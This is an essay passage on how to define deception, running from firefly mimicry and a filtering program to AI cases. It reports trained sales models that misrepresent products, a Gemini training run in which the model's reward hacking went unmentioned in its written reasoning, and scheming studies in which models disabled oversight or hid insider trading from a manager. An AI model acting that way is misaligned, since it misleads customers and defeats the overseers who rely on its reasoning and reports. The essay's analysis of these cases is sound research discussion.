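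I think a commenter on Davis's essay explained better what goes wrong for the prey. The first definition uses only the probability of the true state, but an animal acts on all its probabilities. The predator uses the flash because it raises the prey's probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3 when there is no mate, whereas any other signal would have given the predator away.

In the commenter's own example, someone is searching for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses want to help and one third want to hinder, and everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north goes up from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But the probability for south goes up from 1/4 to 2/3, so the searcher walks the wrong way.

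The same thing can happen to the firefly. Suppose the prey gains 10 points for finding a mate, loses 10 for meeting a predator, and loses 2 for approaching in any case. Without a flash, the expected value of approaching is 10/3 − 10/6 − 2, or about −0.3, so the prey should stay away. After a flash, it is 20/3 − 10/3 − 2, or about 1.3, so the prey should approach. But if a predator is waiting, the actual value is −12. The flash has then made the prey's belief about the predator more accurate while leading it to the wrong decision.

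Another commenter showed that the verdict can also depend on how you divide the possibilities. Suppose 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. If the stranger is an evil liar, the answer has raised your probability for "evil liar" from 2 per cent to about 4, but lowered your probability for "evil" from 51 per cent to about 4. Similarly, if the firefly's prey distinguishes only "mate" from "no mate", the predator's flash lowers the prey's belief in the truth from 2/3 to 1/3, and Davis's first definition counts the flash as deceptive again.

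A definition that considers decisions as well as beliefs therefore counts the firefly's signal as deceptive, but it would also count the shell game. If the ball is under the first cup, finding the third one empty makes a bet on the second look better than it did. But no one in that case showed you the empty cup *because* you would then bet badly, so a definition of deception needs to include the reason for the signal.

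### A program that reports only true outcomes

The predatory firefly's flash misleads males, and it evolved because it misleads them. A short program in Davis's *Algorithms of Deception!* (2019) lets us consider these two facts separately.

A source produces the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16. A program called Reporter passes on every 4, but each other number only one time in five. A second program, Audience, counts the reports and uses their proportions to estimate the source's probabilities. In 1,600 numbers, there will be about 800 ones, 400 twos, 300 threes and 100 fours. Reporter passes on about 160, 80, 60 and 100 of them. Fours make up 100 of these 400 reports, so Audience estimates that a quarter of all numbers are fours, when the true share is a sixteenth. When Davis ran the program on 100,000 numbers, the estimate was 25.2 per cent.

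Every report is true. The error comes from treating the reports as a fair sample, and an audience that knew the rule could correct it by multiplying the counts of ones, twos and threes by five. The adapted prey in the firefly model can't make a similar correction, because it already knows how often predators flash and still can't tell which flashes are theirs.

Davis then imagines Reporter as a man who happens to sell something that Audience needs in proportion to the number of fours. When her plans fail, she accuses him of lying. He is sincerely outraged, because everything he said was true. Nothing in his mind corresponds to an intent to deceive her, just as nothing in the eight-line Python program does.

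But we can't tell from the eight lines why anyone wrote them. Perhaps the supplier tried several filters and kept the one that sold the most. Or perhaps a four marks a rare machine fault, an engineer wrote the filter so that nobody would miss one, and Audience mistook the fault log for a fair sample. The code and Audience's mistake would be the same in both cases.

In the 2019 post, Davis suggested that deception is communication that systematically makes predictions less accurate, which would cover both the engineer and the supplier. The definition in the 2020 essay on intent covers only the supplier, because it requires that the signals were selected for that effect. The later definition is better because the two cases should respond differently to changes. If ones became the profitable number, the supplier's filter would probably start to favour ones, and the engineer's would stay the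 same. If Audience complained, the engineer would explain the filter.

One commenter proposed that Audience ask Reporter whether she can work out the true frequencies from his reports. If he says yes, he is either lying or too incompetent to rely on, and she should stop using him. This would protect Audience without requiring her to determine which is true.

### Definitions with and without intention

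Philosophers traditionally define deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. The intention requirement is meant to exclude accidents, but it also excludes the firefly and the sincere supplier. The false belief requirement excludes a poker player whose large bet creates just enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

Many biologists, and philosophers including Brian Skyrms, count a misleading signal as deceptive if it benefits the sender, whether or not the sender intends to mislead. If misleading signals benefit the sender, something will reinforce them, so they don't keep appearing by accident. Fallis and Lewis agree that reinforcement matters, but show that benefit can be a poor guide to whether a signal will be reinforced. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points in a certain state, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth. But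 the sender also has an uninformative signal that earns 12, and the sender's average reward in that state is 4.5. A process that favours signals with above-average rewards would make the misleading one rarer, so the benefit doesn't explain why anyone sends it.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception by function instead of benefit. The function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A state is deceptive if it has the function of misinforming someone or keeping them from learning something, and it succeeds. A monkey that gives an alarm call by mistake misinforms the others without deceiving them, since monkeys have alarm calls because the calls have been right often enough. An intention can also give something a function, as it does for a screwdriver, so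 the same definition covers human lies and insect mimicry.

This is very close to Davis's definition, and the clause about keeping someone from learning something helps account for the adapted prey. The predator's copy of the mating signal stops the prey from discovering which kind of firefly is there. Fallis and Lewis considered this approach in 2019 and rejected it because, they argued, keeping people ignorant is not the same as deceiving them. That seems right for someone who just says nothing, but less so for a predator whose signal draws its prey closer.

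Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the deceiver benefit, because people tell white lies that help the listener but leave the liar worse off. They found no real animal examples of this and had to invent some, so for animals it may rarely matter whether deception is defined by benefit or by function.

A later paper, *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte 2023), treats deception as a kind of mimicry. The deceptive trait partly copies a model, and its function is to give the receiver the same representation the model would, except that here the representation is false. This fits *Photuris* very well, but it fits Reporter only if we say that a filtered list imitates a fair sample, which is a bit of a stretch, though not absurd.

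Martínez argues in *Deception as cooperation* that functional accounts, Skyrms's in particular, classify some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive. Others have come to accept the functional approach. Vladimir Krstić, whose book *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) has the same title as the Munich experiment, first thought of deception as a kind of manipulation. He credits Fallis, as well as Artiga and Paternotte, with changing his mind.

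### Does the firefly intend anything?

If evolution can supply the function, Viliam's objection about pale skin and vitamin D applies here too. Viliam also worried that readers would start reading "intent" in its usual sense instead of the wide one, and that people already confuse what evolution favours with what a mind is trying to do. Achmiz's test of whether a goal shortens the description excludes skin colour, but it isn't obvious whether it also excludes the firefly.

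The flash timing alone might not pass the test. If Vencl and colleagues are right, the rule "after mating, answer any rhythmic flash in step with it" briefly describes the apparent repertoire without mentioning prey. But the hunting females that Maquitico and colleagues watched had also moved to the places where their prey court. They pressed their lanterns against leaves, possibly to hide how large they were, and usually turned them off some time before attacking. The rule doesn't cover any of this, but "she is trying to catch a male" does so in a few words. Lloyd (2018) called the behaviour "unconscious biological mimicry" but wondered whether a few cases might involve improvised imitation with some fine-tuning.

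I think Achmiz's rule includes the hunting female but would exclude a simpler firefly with one fixed reply. Viliam's question about timescales leads to the same distinction. A female that changes her reply when the male's pattern changes adjusts within an evening, while a fixed reply, like skin colour, could change only over generations.

The simpler firefly would still be deceptive. Some harmless snakes have evolved the coloured rings of the venomous coral snake. A snake can't adjust its rings, just as a man can't choose his complexion, and mentioning a goal adds nothing to the description of either trait. But the rings spread because predators mistook the snakes for dangerous ones, whereas pale skin helps to make vitamin D whatever anyone believes about it. Davis's own definition therefore counts the rings as deceptive, but not the skin, and the snake doesn't need any intent. Deception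 in this sense requires a selection process that worked through someone's mistaken beliefs, and that process can happen entirely outside the animal that sends the signal.

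## An advertisement written by a language model, and deception by AI

The selection that makes a text misleading can also happen outside the language model that writes it. Near the end of the 2020 essay, Davis imagines a company that sells a product as a disinfectant for wolf bites. The product gives you cancer, and you sue for fraud. The company's AI lawyer replies that the company had GPT-5 (which did not exist in 2020) write many versions of the advertisement and kept the one that sold the most, so no human ever consciously intended to deceive you. Davis hopes the court won't accept this defense.

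Hoffman's *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) had described much the same process without a language model. A company shows different versions of its marketing to different customers until it finds the one that attracts the most, and never asks why it works. The process doesn't require the marketing to be true, and most possible claims are false, so Hoffman reasoned that the company will end up making false ones.

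That last step needs more support, because customers don't choose among all possible claims, and whoever writes the versions usually starts from a fairly accurate idea of the product. One has to measure how often selection for sales produces falsehoods.

By Davis's definition, the wolf-bite advertisement is deceptive only if the false claim helped it outsell other versions. If it sold better because of its photograph and the claim was there by chance, the company published a falsehood without algorithmic deception. The company's records might settle this by showing whether versions with the claim outsold versions without it. How the company responds to correction would also be evidence. If it learns the claim is false and just runs the sales filter again, it will probably get another claim that sells for the same reason. In the discussion under the post, Hoffman raised a similar worry, that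 critics might replace the people who say misleading things but leave the incentives unchanged.

### Training a model to sell

The closest real experiment goes further than Davis's example, because it changes the model as well as choosing among its drafts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. In the sales task, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote competing pitches, reasoning before each one. Twenty simulated customers then gave their thoughts on two pitches, and each chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all the customers, each with a different personality.

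In one method, rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning that led to them, and discarded the rest. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the customers would say about the pitches. After training on 1,024 products, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 others. GPT-4o compared the pitches with the product descriptions and flagged misrepresentation.

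| Model and training method | Contests won against untrained version | Misrepresentation before training | Misrepresentation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in every thousand. In one misleading pitch, the trained model praised the "soft and flexible silicone" of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. The rise occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

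So training for sales can make false claims more common. There is less evidence that they became more common *because* customers believed them. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than a third under both methods with almost no gain in sales, so its new false claims can't have added many sales. Perhaps it learned to write more specific pitches, and specific claims are easier to get wrong. In another task, the models wrote social media posts about news articles, and text feedback made both models' posts more popular. Disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's posts but fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent of Llama's.

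A better test would offer customers two pitches that differ only in the word "silicone", then repeat the choice with customers who can read the original description. If customers prefer the false pitch only when they can't check the description, the pitch works by misleading them.

El and Zou also tested whether people share the preferences of the language model that played the twenty customers. For Llama with text feedback, they asked people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People picked the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, so its appeal does carry over to them. But nobody in the experiment received the product, so nobody could find out that a watch case was plastic. Real sellers have to deal with returns and bad reviews, which might make false claims less profitable.

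### Who answers for the advertisement

Under US law, the defence in Davis's story works less well against a charge of deceptive advertising than against a charge of fraud. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, on which El and Zou based their check for misrepresentation, prohibits deceptive business practices. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. Fraud generally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that publishes whatever sells best without checking it might well be reckless.

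Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that intent in law has never been simply a matter of what goes on in someone's mind. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it to corporations, and can treat people who deliberately avoid learning the facts as though they knew them. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had been joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour gave reasonable grounds to believe he was serious. When software makes a contract that no human reviews, the intent lies in the decision to use the software.

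Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider how much initiative an AI system shows, whether it keeps pursuing a goal around obstacles, whether its design invites people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where its owners use it. They tested persistence by asking an AI agent to build a web server while they removed software it needed and corrupted its files. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. This is the same kind of evidence as the woman's re-sorting of her bookshelf.

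They propose to hold people responsible, not the machine. If the law treats an AI system's behaviour as having no legal significance, each person involved can use the system's autonomy as an excuse, roughly as the lawyer in Davis's story does. Treating the behaviour as intentional removes that excuse and leaves developers, companies and users to share the responsibility.

Davis would reach a similar verdict for a different reason. Davis thinks the word "intent" is justified if it helps predict what a system will do. Gervais and Nay treat intent as a tool for assigning responsibility, so the same behaviour might count as intentional in a suit for damages but not in a criminal trial. Dagon, a commenter on Davis's essay, connected these views by suggesting that the law probably uses intent to predict future risk, and could replace it with an estimate of how much punishment would change what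 the agent does. By that standard, it makes sense to punish the company, which controls the filter, but not GPT-5.

### What "the model deceived us" can mean

In Davis's example, GPT-5 only writes the drafts, but researchers also say that models themselves deceive. That claim can mean at least three things, and the silicone watch case can illustrate all of them.

Saying that a language model deceives may mean only that its output misleads. Showing this requires the facts about the watch case and a reader who believes the pitch. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a language model can repeat a misconception simply because its training made the false words likely to come next. Davis would call such repetition a mistake.

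It may mean that training made such claims more common because they misled whoever was scoring them. Showing this requires evidence about the training, including what happens when only the reward changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Until now, people have mostly argued about this qualitatively.

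It may instead mean that the model represents the material as unknown and writes "silicone" to make the customer believe it. Showing this requires evidence of what the model represents and that its expectations about the reader affect what it writes. If the customer says they are already holding the case, a model that plans to mislead should drop the claim, while a model with a trained habit might repeat it.

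Davis's term "algorithmic intent" covers both misleading out of habit and planning to mislead, because a model that plans also selects a misleading statement over accurate ones. But the term doesn't distinguish the two, and they lead to different predictions. A habit should show up in situations that resemble the training, whereas a model that plans may mislead in new ones. The difference is like that between a firefly with one fixed reply and the hunting firefly, which adapts.

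*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, instead defines deception as signals that give the receiver false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the AI system, regardless of the system's mental states. The wolf-bite advertisement does not fit this definition well, because the sale benefits the company and not GPT-5. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* accepts that a behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks, but considers it too coarse to establish that deception explains why a model chose an output.

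*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) starts from a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which someone deceives you if they intentionally cause your decision, you believe something false, and they don't believe it. The version for algorithms replaces belief with operating as though something is true, and it leaves out "intentionally". That makes the definition too broad. It would count the engineer's fault filter in the Reporter example as a deceptive algorithm, because the filter causes Audience to accept a false frequency and doesn't operate as though that frequency were true.

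In 2024, Ward and colleagues offered a way to keep the word "intentionally" without bringing in consciousness. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if it would be willing to act differently once something else guaranteed that effect. Suppose the packaging already convinces every customer that the watch case is silicone. If the model then stops saying so, creating that belief was one of its reasons for saying it. The engineer would keep the fault filter whatever Audience believed about frequencies, so the engineer doesn't intend the false belief. The supplier who chose the same filter to boost sales would no longer need it if Audience already overestimated the fours, so the supplier does intend it. The definition classifies both cases correctly, although it is harder to say what a large language model's options and preferences are than what a supplier's are.

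### A penalty on written reasoning

A training run at Google comes closer than the sales experiment to showing that training selected for concealment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to check whether a model is doing the task or exploiting a flaw in the grading (reward hacking). Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the run, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

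Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong, quotes details of a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

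If the 26 per cent reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half when it had increased.

Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, had made them rarer while the thoughts were visible.

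Whether this was deception in Davis's sense depends on how the penalty worked. If a grader read the reasoning and missed the hacks it didn't mention, leaving them out avoided the penalty because the grader came to a false conclusion. If the penalty applied to certain words, avoiding those words was enough, whatever anyone believed. People who relied on the reasoning would have been wrong in both cases, but only in the first did training favor the omissions because they caused that kind of mistake.

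The figures don't show that the model planned to hide anything. Rewards could have made sentences about hacking rarer even if the model had no representation of a reader. The practical lesson is the same either way, and Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

### Chimpanzees, chess programs and mental language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, worry that researchers read too much into what models do. They compare studies of "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers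 were unconsciously prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs long and just asked for an orange over and over. Nim may have learned only that signing a lot brought food sooner.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes and lack of controls in scheming research up to mid-2025. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. It sometimes disabled their oversight. In another, a model managing a stock portfolio traded on an inside tip and wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit this to its manager. Written reasoning like this, though it resembles a confession, is not a reliable record of what produces an answer. When researchers slipped hints into test questions and models changed their answers to match, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning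 only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think the risk of scheming is serious.

Only part of this criticism applies to Davis's sense of "deceive", which doesn't require a humanlike mind or a truthful account of the model's thoughts. Controls are still needed, since "selected because it misleads" is a claim about causes, which a striking transcript can't establish.

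The wide sense of "deception" may even make it easier to read too much into behaviour. If Nim's trainers gave him the orange because they mistook his signs for sentences, their mistake helped select the signing, and by Davis's definition Nim deceived them. Most people who heard this would picture a cunning ape, which is the misreading Viliam feared.

Some researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks also question whether a description like "it is deceiving us" has to match any identifiable part of the mechanism. Some descriptions do have a simple match, such as a pattern of activity that reliably makes a model refuse a request. But a chess program can be said to know that one move is better than another even if no part of it stores that fact, because the knowledge lies in its whole search through possible moves. Planned deception may be just as spread out, since it draws on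 several abilities, including predicting what the listener will think. A model might also say whatever the listener wants to hear without representing whether it is true, in which case a detector that looks for conflicts between a model's beliefs and its statements would find nothing.

These researchers use "algorithmic" for the mechanism inside a system, while Davis uses it for the aim implied by the system's inputs and outputs, so their doubt doesn't refute his claim. Biologists could work out what the firefly's flash achieves without finding deception in its nerves. But the doubt matters a great deal to anyone who wants advance warning. A model that misleads people only when its inputs suggest nobody will check could pass every behavioural test. Without a working detector, the main reason to suspect it would be the record of what its training rewarded.
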